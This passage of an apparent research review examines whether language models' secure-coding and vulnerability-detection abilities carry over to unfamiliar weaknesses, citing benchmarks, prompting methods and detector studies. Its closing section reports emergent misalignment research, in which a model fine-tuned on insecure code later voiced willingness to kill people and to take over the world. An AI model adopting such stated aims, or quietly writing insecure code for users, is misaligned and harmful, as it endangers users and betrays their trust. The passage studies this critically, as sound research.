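PurpCode's training examples of vulnerable code cover 90 CWEs. The researchers excluded benchmark code from training and checked their prompts for overlapping text, but they did not exclude the benchmarks' CWEs. University teams also attacked a smaller PurpCode model in a competition, and the researchers reused 1,000 of those conversations to test the 32B version. It gave secure answers in 77.6% of them, compared with 57.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. This is a good test of unfamiliar prompts because the attackers could phrase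 their requests in ways the model had never seen. But the researchers used CodeGuru to identify insecure programs, so a vulnerability outside its rules would have counted as a success for the model.

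## Security guidance given at the time of writing code

Developers can also put security advice in a model's prompt without changing its weights. This gives another way to distinguish new learning from existing knowledge. Advice adds little knowledge about weaknesses it does not mention, so if the model also avoids those more often, it was probably failing to apply something it already knew.

### Reminders that contain no security facts

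The simplest advice is a reminder to write secure code. It names no weakness, so any improvement has to come from what the model already knows. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested such a reminder on four recent models. Their benchmark, LSCBench, has 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The task descriptions never mention security, and hidden tests check whether the program works and whether it resists an attack on the original vulnerability. In a second run, they added one sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

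| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The share of working programs changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, so three of the four models had learned a good deal about security but applied it only when asked.

Other results are less consistent. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites a test on BaxBench, a benchmark of complete web back ends, in which a security reminder helped reasoning models but not others. It also cites a study of five models in which security prompts changed the mix of weaknesses without significantly reducing the total. Al Mamun and Uddin gave the coding agent Claude Code 48 tasks, first asking only for working code and then for code that was also secure.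 The share that was secure rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that worked fell from 94.2% to 88.8%, so the share that was both secure and working barely changed.

### Knowing a rule and noticing that it applies

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, measured knowledge of secure programming rules separately from their use. They turned 456 published rules into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. All four systems tested averaged at least 86.2% on every set of rules. Yet one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote working and secure code for only 41.2% of the tasks in CWEval and 3.8% of those in BaxBench. Many of the BaxBench failures were programs that did not run, so security flaws account for only part of the gap between its answers and its code.

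Answering a question about a rule is also much easier than noticing that the rule applies while doing another task. The questions covered what a rule says, when it applies, how to follow it and why breaking it causes a vulnerability. On the rules for C and C++, all four systems did worst on the "why" questions, which come closest to working out what an attacker could do.

Models can recognize flaws in code like their own. In *Broken by Default* (2026), older models found 70 of 89 flaws when asked to review code, while a security instruction given when the code was being written improved results by only about 4 points. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes a model that added the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" to an insecure program it wrote.

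Wu and colleagues draw a different conclusion from LSCBench. Most programs stayed insecure even with the reminder, and they take this as a sign that models still lack knowledge of secure coding. Their results by type of weakness suggest that both groups may be partly right. With the reminder, the three models that improved reached about 50% on memory safety, file paths and deserialization. They stayed near the bottom on information exposure and on server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which a user gets a server to contact an address of the user's choosing. Defending against these two requires a policy that the task never states, such as which addresses the server should refuse. A model can know what request forgery is and still not work out which addresses matter in a particular program. Working that out is close to what transferable judgment requires, although some of these policies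 may be impossible to infer from the task.

### RESCUE: advice distilled from code pairs

*RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) gave models more specific advice and tested it on weaknesses the advice did not cover. It grouped 704 pairs of flawed and repaired Python, C and C++ programs from SafeCoder's training data by CWE. GPT-4o summarized each group in batches of up to ten pairs, then merged the summaries until one list of guidelines remained for each weakness. One guideline is to replace `yaml.load` with `yaml.safe_load`. GPT-4o also summarized the causes of each weakness. A separate program cut the code examples to the statements connected with the repair, which shortened them from about 90 lines to 17.

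In RESCUE, the model first drafts a program and describes a vulnerability that the task might lead to. RESCUE then chooses up to four likely weaknesses by comparing this description with the stored causes, and the functions called in the draft with those in the stored examples. It looks for the best-matching code example for these weaknesses. The model writes its final program with that example and the guidelines for the same weakness in its prompt. RESCUE discards weak matches, so the model may get no advice on some tasks.

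Shi and Zhang tested RESCUE on CodeGuard+, where a program succeeds only if it passes both functional tests and CodeQL's security checks. For five models, they reported separate results for the 52 tasks whose weakness appears in RESCUE's stored material and the 42 whose weakness does not.

| Model | Seen weaknesses, without → with RESCUE | Unseen weaknesses, without → with RESCUE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 68.2% → 78.1% | 49.3% → 50.2% |
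| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6% → 76.8% | 44.5% → 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.6% → 73.3% | 52.8% → 55.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.2% → 64.2% | 39.5% → 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.1% → 76.9% | 56.4% → 60.7% |

The average gain was 8.7 points on seen weaknesses (range −1.0 to +20.2) and 3.9 points on unseen ones (range +0.9 to +6.7). All five models improved on the unseen weaknesses, but only slightly. With 42 tasks, a gain of 3.9 points is equivalent to between one and two tasks going from always failing to always passing.

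Shi and Zhang offer three explanations for the gain on unseen weaknesses. Different CWEs can share a pattern, as many kinds of buffer overflow do. The guidelines may be general enough to apply beyond the weakness they came from. The guidelines may also prompt the model to use what it learned in pretraining.

Their data cannot separate these explanations. If shared patterns were responsible, the gains should be concentrated in weaknesses closely related to the stored ones, but the published results are not broken down by individual weakness. Testing whether the guidelines themselves carried over would require removing them and looking at the unseen tasks alone. Shi and Zhang removed them only for all 94 tasks together, which lowered the scores of three models by 0.9 to 4.8 points. They also did not compare RESCUE with a plain reminder about security, which would show how much of the gain came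 from mentioning security at all. Llama3.1-8B improved only on the weaknesses its advice did not cover. This would be odd if the content of the advice caused most of the gain, but it is one small model and the result may be chance.

RESCUE also helped with Go and JavaScript, although its stored examples contain neither language. In Go, DeepSeek-V3 gained 21 points, while the other two models gained about 5, or one task out of 19. Advice or training in one language often helps in another, as it did with SafeCoder, but this test did not separate seen from unseen weaknesses.

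### PRECEPT: principles that change with an agent's failures

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers as *SoK*, studied how specific advice has to be before it helps. They tested three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code), all running the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They chose tasks on which the agents often wrote working but insecure Python code and added advice at six levels of detail.

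| Advice in the prompt | Programs that worked but had the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 principles in a guide from OWASP | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3% |
| The principle restated for that kind of code | 16.7% |
| What this particular program must check | 6.9% |
| Description of the correct solution | 8.1% |

Guo and colleagues could distinguish an effect from chance only at the last three levels. For a program that stores users' data in a cache, the relevant OWASP principles include "Validate data length." The restated version is an instruction to limit both the number of entries and the size of each entry whenever code adds a caller's data to a shared, long-lived store. The agent has less to reason through with this version, because somebody has already worked out where the general principle applies.

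The agents learned even less from a single repair. When an agent had fixed a flaw and the fix was still in the conversation, it repeated the flaw in 13.9% of attempts at a variant of the same task, down from 36.7%. On a different task with the same CWE, the rate was 20.0%, compared with 18.3% for agents that had seen no fix. The agents applied the repair to similar code but did not generalize it to a different task with the same weakness.

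PRECEPT tries to produce the restated principles automatically. It starts with published principles and runs the agent on training tasks. Separate instances of the same model then examine each failure to decide whether a principle was missing, unread, misapplied or too strict. They draft a revision that describes where the principle applies, what the code must check and which behavior it must still allow. PRECEPT accepts a revision only if new runs suggest it helps without breaking too many working programs.

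On 129 new tasks from SeCodePLT, a Python benchmark, the share of working programs that were secure rose from 80–82% without advice to 97–98.5% with it. A plain reminder added about 2 to 3 points. But all 17 weaknesses in the test tasks had also appeared in training, so this result shows transfer to new tasks but doesn't test transfer to new weaknesses.

For Codex, about three-fifths of the net improvement came from one weakness, failure to limit resource use (CWE-770). On these tasks, Codex never wrote a secure program without advice or with the published principles, but it did in 68% of attempts with the revised principles. On command injection (CWE-77), the share of programs that both worked and were secure fell from 69% to 46%. One principle, learned from another weakness, was to fill in text templates with a particular Python function, which broke templates that used a different notation.

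The results by CWE also show that a weakness's CWE number is a poor guide to its difficulty. Without advice, Codex handled all ten SeCodePLT tasks on server-side request forgery correctly in every attempt, while the six stronger models in LSCBench succeeded in only 2.4% of attempts on that benchmark's tasks for the same weakness, most likely because the two benchmarks' tasks demand different things.

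Guo and colleagues then applied principles learned on one benchmark to another, using Qwen Code. Principles learned on SeCodePLT raised the secure share of working Python programs in CWEval from 70.2% to 88.6%. The published principles that served as the starting point for CWEval did about as well without any learning, at 89.9%, but more programs worked with the learned principles (87.9% against 79.0%). Across all five CWEval languages, however, the published principles did better, with about 70% of programs both working and secure, against about 62% with the learned ones.

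In a second run, which comes closer to a test on held-out weaknesses, the researchers split CWEval so that no weakness in the test tasks appeared among the 73 training tasks. Principles learned from those tasks, starting from a published set, did about as well on the test as the published set. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small and narrow training set, but the run provides no evidence that lessons about some weaknesses helped with others.

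PRECEPT did not help on SusVibes, a set of feature requests for real Python projects that *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced. Codex produced working and secure code in 6.9% of attempts both with and without the learned principles. In one task from Jinja, a library that generates web pages, the agent correctly escaped the values of HTML attributes, as its principle required, but the vulnerability was in the attributes' names. To find it, the agent needed to consider which parts of the page an outsider could influence, and the principle covered only one of them. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), most working solutions to SusVibes tasks are insecure even when the request includes hints about the vulnerability.

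### SecGent: covering the whole catalog

Unlike RESCUE, which uses a small collection of examples, SecGent uses 944 CWE records. These cover almost every known weakness, so the advice does not need to carry over from one weakness to another. SecGent also writes its own tests and uses them to repair the program. With SecGent, the average share of CWEval programs that worked and were secure rose from 51.7% to 71.6% across four open-weight models, and the share for Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 81.2% to 92.1%. Repairs accounted for only a small part of the improvement.

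In 13 of the 119 tasks, SecGent failed to retrieve the weakness named by the benchmark. On those tasks, 64.6% of its programs still passed the security tests, compared with 47.7% for models given only the task. Al Mamun and Uddin suggest that related advice may still be useful. In four of the 13 tasks, SecGent had found another weakness that the security tests covered. For the other nine, as in RESCUE's comparison, the models without SecGent got no reminder to think about security, so a reminder alone might explain any improvement. Irrelevant advice can also do harm. In one JavaScript task about deserialization, SecGent retrieved advice about file paths, and the number of working programs fell from 15 to 4 out of 20.

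Wide coverage is sensible for known weaknesses, and developers can rebuild SecGent's collection whenever MITRE updates the catalog. The collection cannot provide advice on a new class of vulnerability until someone has written an entry for it.

### What prompting can reveal about trained preferences

These results make it more plausible that models improve on held-out weaknesses after training because they start using security knowledge they already had. If one sentence with no technical content can raise a model's rate of secure code by 15 to 21 points, security training could do the same without teaching any principle. A fair test of transfer would therefore compare the trained model with the original model given a security reminder, on the same held-out weaknesses.

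Patir and colleagues made a similar comparison but did not hold any weaknesses out of training. After SafeCoder training, Qwen2.5-14B scored within a point of the original model on the questions about security rules. On CWEval, it wrote working and secure code for 40.3% of tasks, compared with 41.2% for the original model and 42.9% for the original with a security prompt. On BaxBench, SafeCoder training scored 8.4% and the security prompt 5.1%. Because the training barely changed the model's scores on the security questions, its benefit on BaxBench probably came from how the model wrote code.

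Shi and Zhang tested three models with both RESCUE and SafeCoder, which draw on much of the same data. Fine-tuning with SafeCoder raised the share of working and secure programs on CodeGuard+ by an average of 1.5 points, while RESCUE raised it by 7.3. SafeCoder did worse partly because it broke more programs. The code pairs evidently contained useful information that this kind of fine-tuning did not teach, at least to small models.

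Prompting experiments cannot show what a different training method would teach. A prompt is only part of what the model reads, and on SusVibes, PRECEPT's principles made up only 0.11% of the text the agent processed. A trained preference is present at every step. Training also uses hundreds or thousands of examples, so a model trained on many repairs might generalize even though the agents failed to generalize from one.

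The gains from reminders also do not predict how a model would handle a new class of vulnerability. The model would have to infer the danger from how the program behaves, which models rarely did for request forgery in LSCBench.

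## Detecting unfamiliar weaknesses in existing code

Researchers also train language models to detect flaws in existing code. One small detector, VulnLLM-R, did about as well on weaknesses absent from its training data as on the full test set, while a version trained to answer without reasoning did much worse. This is some of the best published evidence that training can carry over to unfamiliar weaknesses. But other studies found that detectors often rely on quirks of their datasets, and that models often reach a correct verdict but explain it wrongly.

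### How detection differs from writing code

A model that writes code needs to find only one safe program among many possible ones. If it always parameterizes its database queries, it never has to work out whether a value comes from an attacker. A detector has to analyze whatever the programmer wrote. If a query is built from several strings, the detector has to trace where each one came from, which may depend on functions it cannot see. It also has to avoid flagging safe code that looks like flawed code.

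A model that detects vulnerabilities well does not necessarily write secure code, as *Broken by Default* found with older models. A request for a security review gives the model the flawed code and tells it to look for vulnerabilities. When the model writes code, it has to anticipate them while working on something else.

Someone writing code cautiously can avoid a class of flaw that nobody has named without knowing about it, for example by strictly limiting a program's input, but a detector has to notice the flaw and report it. VulnLLM-R's instructions require exactly one CWE number whenever it calls a program vulnerable, so it could not give a fully correct answer for a class without a CWE entry.

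### Precision, recall and the F1 score

Most detection studies report an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision ($P$) is the share of flagged programs that are really vulnerable, and recall ($R$) is the share of vulnerable programs that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of vulnerable programs that the detector flags, $FP$ is the number of safe programs it flags, and $FN$ is the number of vulnerable programs it misses. Suppose a test has 50 vulnerable and 50 safe programs, and a detector flags 60 of them, including 40 of the vulnerable ones. Its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 score is 0.73.

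F1 doesn't count the safe programs a detector correctly passes, so it can overstate the performance of a detector that flags too many programs. On the same test, a detector that called every program vulnerable would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. That detector would score lower on a test with a smaller share of vulnerable programs, so F1 scores are hard to compare between tests where that share differs.

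### VulnLLM-R's results on held-out weaknesses

In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, to imitate the reasoning of two larger "teacher" models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Each teacher analyzed every training program eight times, and the researchers kept the shortest analysis that reached the right answer. If every attempt failed, they gave the teachers written hints and tried again. They wrote 73 hints for 19 CWEs, which produced about 30% more usable data. One hint was to make sure that a program checks an array index against both the lower and upper bounds before using it. The researchers then removed the hints, so the small model saw only the code and the teacher's analysis. Finally, they trained it on shortened versions of the analyses.

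The main training set had 2,562 Python functions covering 18 CWEs and 9,233 C and C++ functions covering 31. About half of the functions were safe. The tests covered the same CWEs plus held-out ones, six in Python and 14 in C and C++. The table gives F1 scores, and the columns for all weaknesses include the held-out CWEs.

| Version | Python, all | Python, held-out | C, all | C, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
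| Final model | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 |
| Trained to answer without reasoning | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 |
| "Base" | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 |

On the full tests, the version without reasoning beat the final model by 0.074 in Python and 0.047 in C, but on held-out weaknesses it trailed by 0.222 and 0.093. Pattern matching would produce this result. A model that has learned which function names and arrangements of code go with each listed weakness can do very well on those weaknesses, but those signs may be missing or misleading elsewhere. That version's score also drops more from trained to held-out weaknesses than the table suggests, because the full test includes the held-out cases, which lower its score. The final model scored almost as well on unfamiliar weaknesses as on the full tests, as we would expect if it followed what each program did with its data.

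Nie and colleagues describe the "base" model in two conflicting ways, which complicates this explanation. Their introduction says it performs poorly and does not reason, and they take its results as a sign that the final model's generalization came from their training. But their description of the versions compared says "base" was trained on the teachers' raw reasoning, without the filtering, hints or summaries. If the second description is correct, learning to reason did not by itself produce transfer, since this version did worst on held-out weaknesses in C. Much of the reasoning it was trained on was probably wrong, because the teachers solved only a small fraction of the programs without hints. The comparison also leaves out the original Qwen model, whose scores on held-out weaknesses would show how well it could detect them before this training.

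The final model differs from the one that answers directly in more than reasoning. The hints could affect only the written analyses, so the model that answers directly never benefited from them. A hint about checking both ends of an array would help with almost any bounds error, even if its CWE number was not in the training set.

The scoring may also have disadvantaged the version without reasoning. Nie and colleagues compared models on whether they identified the correct CWE, and this version had learned to answer with CWE numbers from a training set that excluded the held-out weaknesses. It may sometimes have recognized that a program was vulnerable but answered with a CWE number it had seen in training. Separate scores for the verdict and the CWE would show how often this happened, but the researchers report only one score for held-out weaknesses.

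The Python test has only 71 vulnerable and 71 safe programs for 24 CWEs. If they are evenly spread, the six held-out weaknesses account for about 36 programs, and around eight different verdicts would be enough to produce the gap of 0.222. The C and C++ test has 507 vulnerable programs, perhaps 160 of them with held-out weaknesses, so its smaller gap is less likely to be due to chance. However, another comparison in the paper lists the final model's score for C and C++ as 0.601 instead of 0.737, without explaining the difference. This difference is larger than the final model's lead on held-out weaknesses in C.

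The researchers do not name the held-out CWEs, so readers can't check how many have a close relative in the training set. The teacher models' training data almost certainly covered all of them, and the teachers could have passed on some of that knowledge. Reasoning models often consider several weaknesses before answering. In one analysis that Nie and colleagues print, the model rules out a null pointer error, a buffer overflow and a use-after-free error in turn. If the teachers ruled out held-out weaknesses in the same way while analyzing other flaws, the small model learned something about weaknesses supposedly absent from its training. The small model's pretraining data also included public security material, and writing out an analysis may simply have helped the model recall it.

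VulnLLM-R scored 0.870 on Java programs, compared with 0.727 for the version without reasoning, although this training set contained no Java. But all the Java programs came from Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs that also supplied C and C++ training examples. The Java programs may therefore contain the same constructions as the training examples.

### Shortcuts and independent tests

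VulnLLM-R's held-out Python and C programs came from the same collections as its training programs. A detector could therefore learn a shortcut, a feature that tends to accompany the label "vulnerable" in a particular collection but is unrelated to the flaw. Nie and colleagues ran into this problem in an early attempt, when their only safe programs were patched versions of vulnerable ones. The two versions often differed by only a few lines, and the model learned to recognize superficial signs of a patch. The researchers then added ordinary safe functions to the training set.

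Nie and colleagues cite Niklas Risse and Marcel Böhme on the danger of detectors relying on shortcuts. According to *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025), Risse, Jing Liu and Böhme pointed out in a 2025 paper that many functions labeled vulnerable cannot be judged in isolation. For example, a function that copies text into a buffer without checking the text's length is safe if every caller checks it first, and vulnerable otherwise. A detector that is given only this function and still classifies it correctly is probably using some other clue, such as the function's length or the project's coding style.

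To measure the effect, Li, Bui and colleagues built an independent test called BenchVul. It has 50 vulnerable functions and 50 repaired ones for each of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses. Where there were too few real examples, the team added generated ones. Reviewers judged 92% of 275 sampled pairs to be correct. The team trained several models on existing datasets, then tested each on BenchVul and on unused examples from the dataset it was trained on. The table gives the accuracy of UniXcoder, a small code model. Random guessing would score about 50% on BenchVul.

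| Training data | Test from the same dataset | BenchVul |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 77.6% | 51.9% |
| CVEfixes | 71.3% | 60.7% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 59.5% | 52.3% |
| SafeCoder | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| TitanVul | 58.4% | 76.7% |

After training on BigVul, UniXcoder did barely better than chance on BenchVul. It flagged 91% of the vulnerable functions but also most of the safe ones. Its F1 score was 0.651, slightly below the 0.667 it would have gotten by flagging every function.

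The model failed even on familiar weaknesses when the data came from elsewhere, so unfamiliarity does not explain this failure. BigVul consists largely of memory errors in C and C++, yet the model's accuracy on BenchVul's C and C++ functions was only 55.2%, and it did not exceed 61% on any of the 25 weaknesses. The model had apparently learned to recognize BigVul's examples rather than the flaws in them. Earlier studies had found that only about a quarter of BigVul's vulnerability fixes were valid, which would encourage this kind of learning.

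TitanVul, the team's own training set, combines 38,863 vulnerable functions and their fixes from seven public collections, after language models filtered out changes that did not seem to fix a vulnerability. UniXcoder scored much higher on BenchVul after training on TitanVul than after training on all the public data unfiltered, which gave 64.7%, so the filtering helped. But BenchVul may also be easier than TitanVul's own test, because BenchVul's creators chose flaws that are visible within a single function.

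Adding generated examples to TitanVul raised accuracy on BenchVul to 87.4%. Li, Bui and colleagues made these examples with the same system they used to fill the gaps in BenchVul. Accuracy on hard-coded passwords and keys rose from 60% to 83%. The merged public datasets contained only 21 real examples of this weakness, so more than half of the 50 vulnerable functions in the test must be generated. The researchers checked for duplicates, but programs from one generator can share a style without being copies, and part of the improvement may come from another shortcut, recognizing that style.

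The amount of training data for each weakness also matters. *LLMxCPG* (2025) describes a fine-tuned detector that did well on memory buffer errors (CWE-119) but poorly on out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125), one of their subtypes, and suggests that the training data had too few examples of the subtype. Tree-like Self-Play's results were similarly uneven across these two weaknesses. *VulInstruct* (2025) reports better detection of rare weaknesses when a model receives written security specifications. The rare weaknesses are the less common half of 62 CWEs and together make up 8.3% of the vulnerable samples. Better detection of them is useful for developers, but a rare weakness can still be well documented, so it may already be familiar to the model.

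In *VULPO* (2025), all the models tested did fairly well on classic buffer overflows and integer overflows but poorly on improper access control (CWE-284). The paper attributes the better results to recognizable patterns in the code. Detecting improper access control requires information about who should be allowed to do what, which the code may not contain. Models writing code for LSCBench had similar trouble with request forgery.

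### Newer vulnerabilities and private code

Another way to look for memorization is to compare a model's performance on vulnerabilities published before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Dozono, Engesser and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, did this with 100 vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects. They gave five models the files that developers later changed to fix each flaw and asked which methods (functions in a class) were vulnerable. An answer counted as a success if it included at least one method the developers had changed.

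| Model | Knowledge cutoff | F1, CVE record before 2023 (81 cases) | F1, CVE record from 2023 on (19 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

All five models scored lower on the later cases, but the difference in F1 was statistically significant only for o3-mini. GPT-4o's recall dropped significantly. The split between earlier and later cases also does not match the models' training cutoffs. Of the 19 later cases, one has a CVE record from 2024 and 18 have records from 2023, and every model's training data covered most or all of 2023. Dozono and colleagues add that the vulnerable code may be older than its CVE record, in which case a model could have been trained on the code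 but not on a description of the flaw.

The researchers found a larger difference when they tested the same models on 35 vulnerabilities from Teamscale, a closed-source commercial product. Average precision fell from 56% on the open-source projects to 34% on Teamscale, and F1 fell by about 20 points. This suggests that models benefit from having seen public projects. But Teamscale is only one product, and it may be harder to analyze for other reasons. GPT-4o also did slightly better on Teamscale's injection flaws than on the public ones.

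Nie and colleagues saw possible memorization when testing models on code from the web server Nginx. o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly flagged use-after-free errors that depended on how Nginx processes requests, although the code they received did not show how it does so. VulnLLM-R missed some of these errors. The larger models' training data probably included information about Nginx's internals, which helps in practice but makes the test less informative about their reasoning.

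None of these comparisons involves a novel class. The Java vulnerabilities belong to four old CWEs, including path traversal and cross-site scripting, and the Teamscale ones are injection and access-control flaws. *VULPO* also reports generalization to "unseen CVEs", but a new CVE record usually describes another case of a known weakness. An agent built on VulnLLM-R found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in five popular projects, which shows that the model can find new flaws in real code but doesn't show that it can recognize a new type of flaw.

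### Correct verdicts with wrong explanations

A model can answer "vulnerable" correctly by chance, or because the code resembles a known example, so several recent studies check whether the model has identified the actual flaw. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 114 real vulnerabilities and the repaired version of each program. They compared each model's explanation with an account of the true cause, drawn from the fix, bug reports and developers' discussions. In 30.3% of cases where the verdict was correct, the explanation was wrong.

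GPT-5 made the comparisons, and the researchers checked its judgments against human ones. It misjudged 9% of the explanations it rejected and 1.5% of those it accepted, so correcting for this would leave the figure at about 29%. The standard was fairly lenient, because an explanation passed if it named the right cause, even when other steps were wrong.

One of their examples shows how a good coding habit can mislead a detector. A C function used `strncpy` in a way that read outside a buffer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the function vulnerable, but it attributed the flaw to a later call to `sprintf` and described the faulty use of `strncpy` as "good practice". Tree-like Self-Play's training presented `strncpy` as the secure alternative to `strcpy`. That is usually sensible, but a model that assumes `strncpy` is always safe will miss cases where the programmer gave it the wrong length.

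Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, examined the steps in models' analyses as well as their conclusions. They asked six models to complete a structured record of each analysis, listing the relevant variables, the possible paths through the program, and each point where memory or another resource changed state. For a use-after-free error, the record should show the allocation, the release and the later use. VERA, a mostly rule-based checker, compared the record with the code and looked for contradictions. The table shows how often it found each type of error.

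| Error in the written analysis | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or invented variables and operations | 51% | 48% |
| Use of a path that the record never defined | 23% | 22% |
| Missing step in a variable's history | 31% | 31% |
| Wrong change of state, such as a release that never happens | 39% | 39% |
| Contradiction between the analysis and the findings or verdict | 64% | 59% |

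These analyses contained errors at almost the same rate whether the verdict was correct or incorrect. If the verdicts had depended on the analyses, we would expect fewer errors behind the correct ones. But some of the errors may be mistakes in filling in a demanding form, such as forgetting to define a path, rather than misunderstandings of the program. A model's written analysis also may not describe the process that produced its answer. The result shows the explanations are unreliable, but it is weaker evidence about how the models reached their verdicts.

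The false alarms are better evidence of pattern matching. Of the 1,468 functions that all six models examined, every model wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions, but only 37 vulnerable ones were missed by all six. In about half of the pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, the models' records contained the same type of contradiction for both versions. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the code's general structure rather than to the flaw. Missing context could also explain some of the shared false alarms, because a function can look unsafe when the check that protects it is elsewhere.

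Newer models had the same difficulty in a smaller test by Hu and colleagues, who used 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from SVEN's data. All the vulnerable functions had use-after-free errors, a weakness discussed extensively in any current model's training data.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Vulnerable functions given the right CWE | Pairs with both versions called vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
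| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 16% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 59% | 13% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 13% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 3% | 58% |

Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as a published vulnerability, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. In one case it reported a vulnerability in both the flawed and the repaired version of a Linux kernel function, citing the same CVE record for each. It relied on recall of a vulnerability in similar code instead of checking whether the flaw was still there.

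Models often have difficulty judging whether an attacker can exploit suspicious code. VulnLLM-R flagged a C function that checks whether a file exists and then opens it. Its explanation described an attacker replacing the file between the two steps, which is a real and well-known danger, but did not establish that anyone could do so in this case. The file was probably in a protected system directory where ordinary users cannot replace it.

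Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, found similar problems when tools searched whole projects. They examined 6,442 warnings from detectors based on language models and from traditional analyzers, and 5,896 were false alarms. In 3,734 of these, the tool had misclassified an important point in the program, such as where untrusted data enters or where it could do harm. That total includes warnings from the traditional analyzers, so it does not measure language models alone. In a separate test on 265 known vulnerabilities, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code found the largest share, but all 265 came from eight established CWEs.

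Training a model on explanations can improve the explanations it gives. Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to state which earlier steps each step in its reasoning depends on, and rewarded it for both a complete chain and a correct conclusion. When the prompt specified which CWE to look for, the model scored 78.9% on an F1 measure that also requires the right explanation, compared with 76.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such prompts help little with a novel class because they specify which weakness to consider.

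*VULREAD* (Mukhtar, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier detector, R2Vul, could give a wrong explanation even though its training had rewarded sound reasoning over flawed reasoning. For example, R2Vul correctly flagged a function with a memory leak but attributed the problem to a different memory error and mentioned an unrelated CVE. *VULREAD* also reports that models tend to name common or closely related CWEs when the real weakness is rare. Its own method uses a network of relationships between CWE entries to generate correct and incorrect explanations for training. On average, this improved CWE identification by about 30% when every weakness counted equally and by 18% when every program did, so rarer weaknesses probably benefited most. But the method defines a good explanation as one that agrees with the CWE catalog. For a novel class, that would reward a model for choosing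 the nearest existing entry, even if the usual fix for that entry would not work.

Most of these tests understate what current systems can do, because the model sees only part of a program and cannot run it. Frontier models with access to a whole project have found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. An agent that can run the program can also check a suspected flaw by trying to trigger it, so a mistaken first guess matters less.

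## Evidence for a general disposition toward secure or insecure code

If a model represents insecure code as a single general concept, training it on a few weaknesses could teach it to avoid many others. But training on SQL injection should do little to prevent insecure file permissions if the model has learned a separate pattern for each weakness. Recent experiments support a mixture of the two. Different weaknesses share some internal signal in models, but attempts to make the models' code more secure work much better for some weaknesses than for others.

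Even a general change in a model's disposition, meaning its tendency to write secure code when nobody asks for it, would not necessarily help it recognize unfamiliar flaws. Recognizing flaws is a separate ability, and the results with security reminders suggest that a model can have it without using it.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for a general disposition comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with vulnerable code and no warning to the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions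 that Betley's team had picked because they produced interesting behavior, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

The most informative control kept the vulnerable code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), this removed most of the misalignment. Since the code was the same, the model had probably generalized from the apparent intent behind the answers. Later results are less clear. The same paper cites a study of open-weight models in which models trained with the classroom requests were still more misaligned than the original model, and the paper's own ratings did not distinguish between training with the classroom requests and training with the original ones.

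Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models showed it in both training runs. Those two models each have more than 200 billion parameters. The models in the held-out tests of SVEN, SafeCoder and Tree-like Self-Play had at most 7 billion, so those tests may have missed a general shift that occurs only in much larger models.

The effect also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task after 8 of 40 steps, before its other answers became measurably worse. A model can therefore learn to write insecure code without a detectable change in its general behavior.

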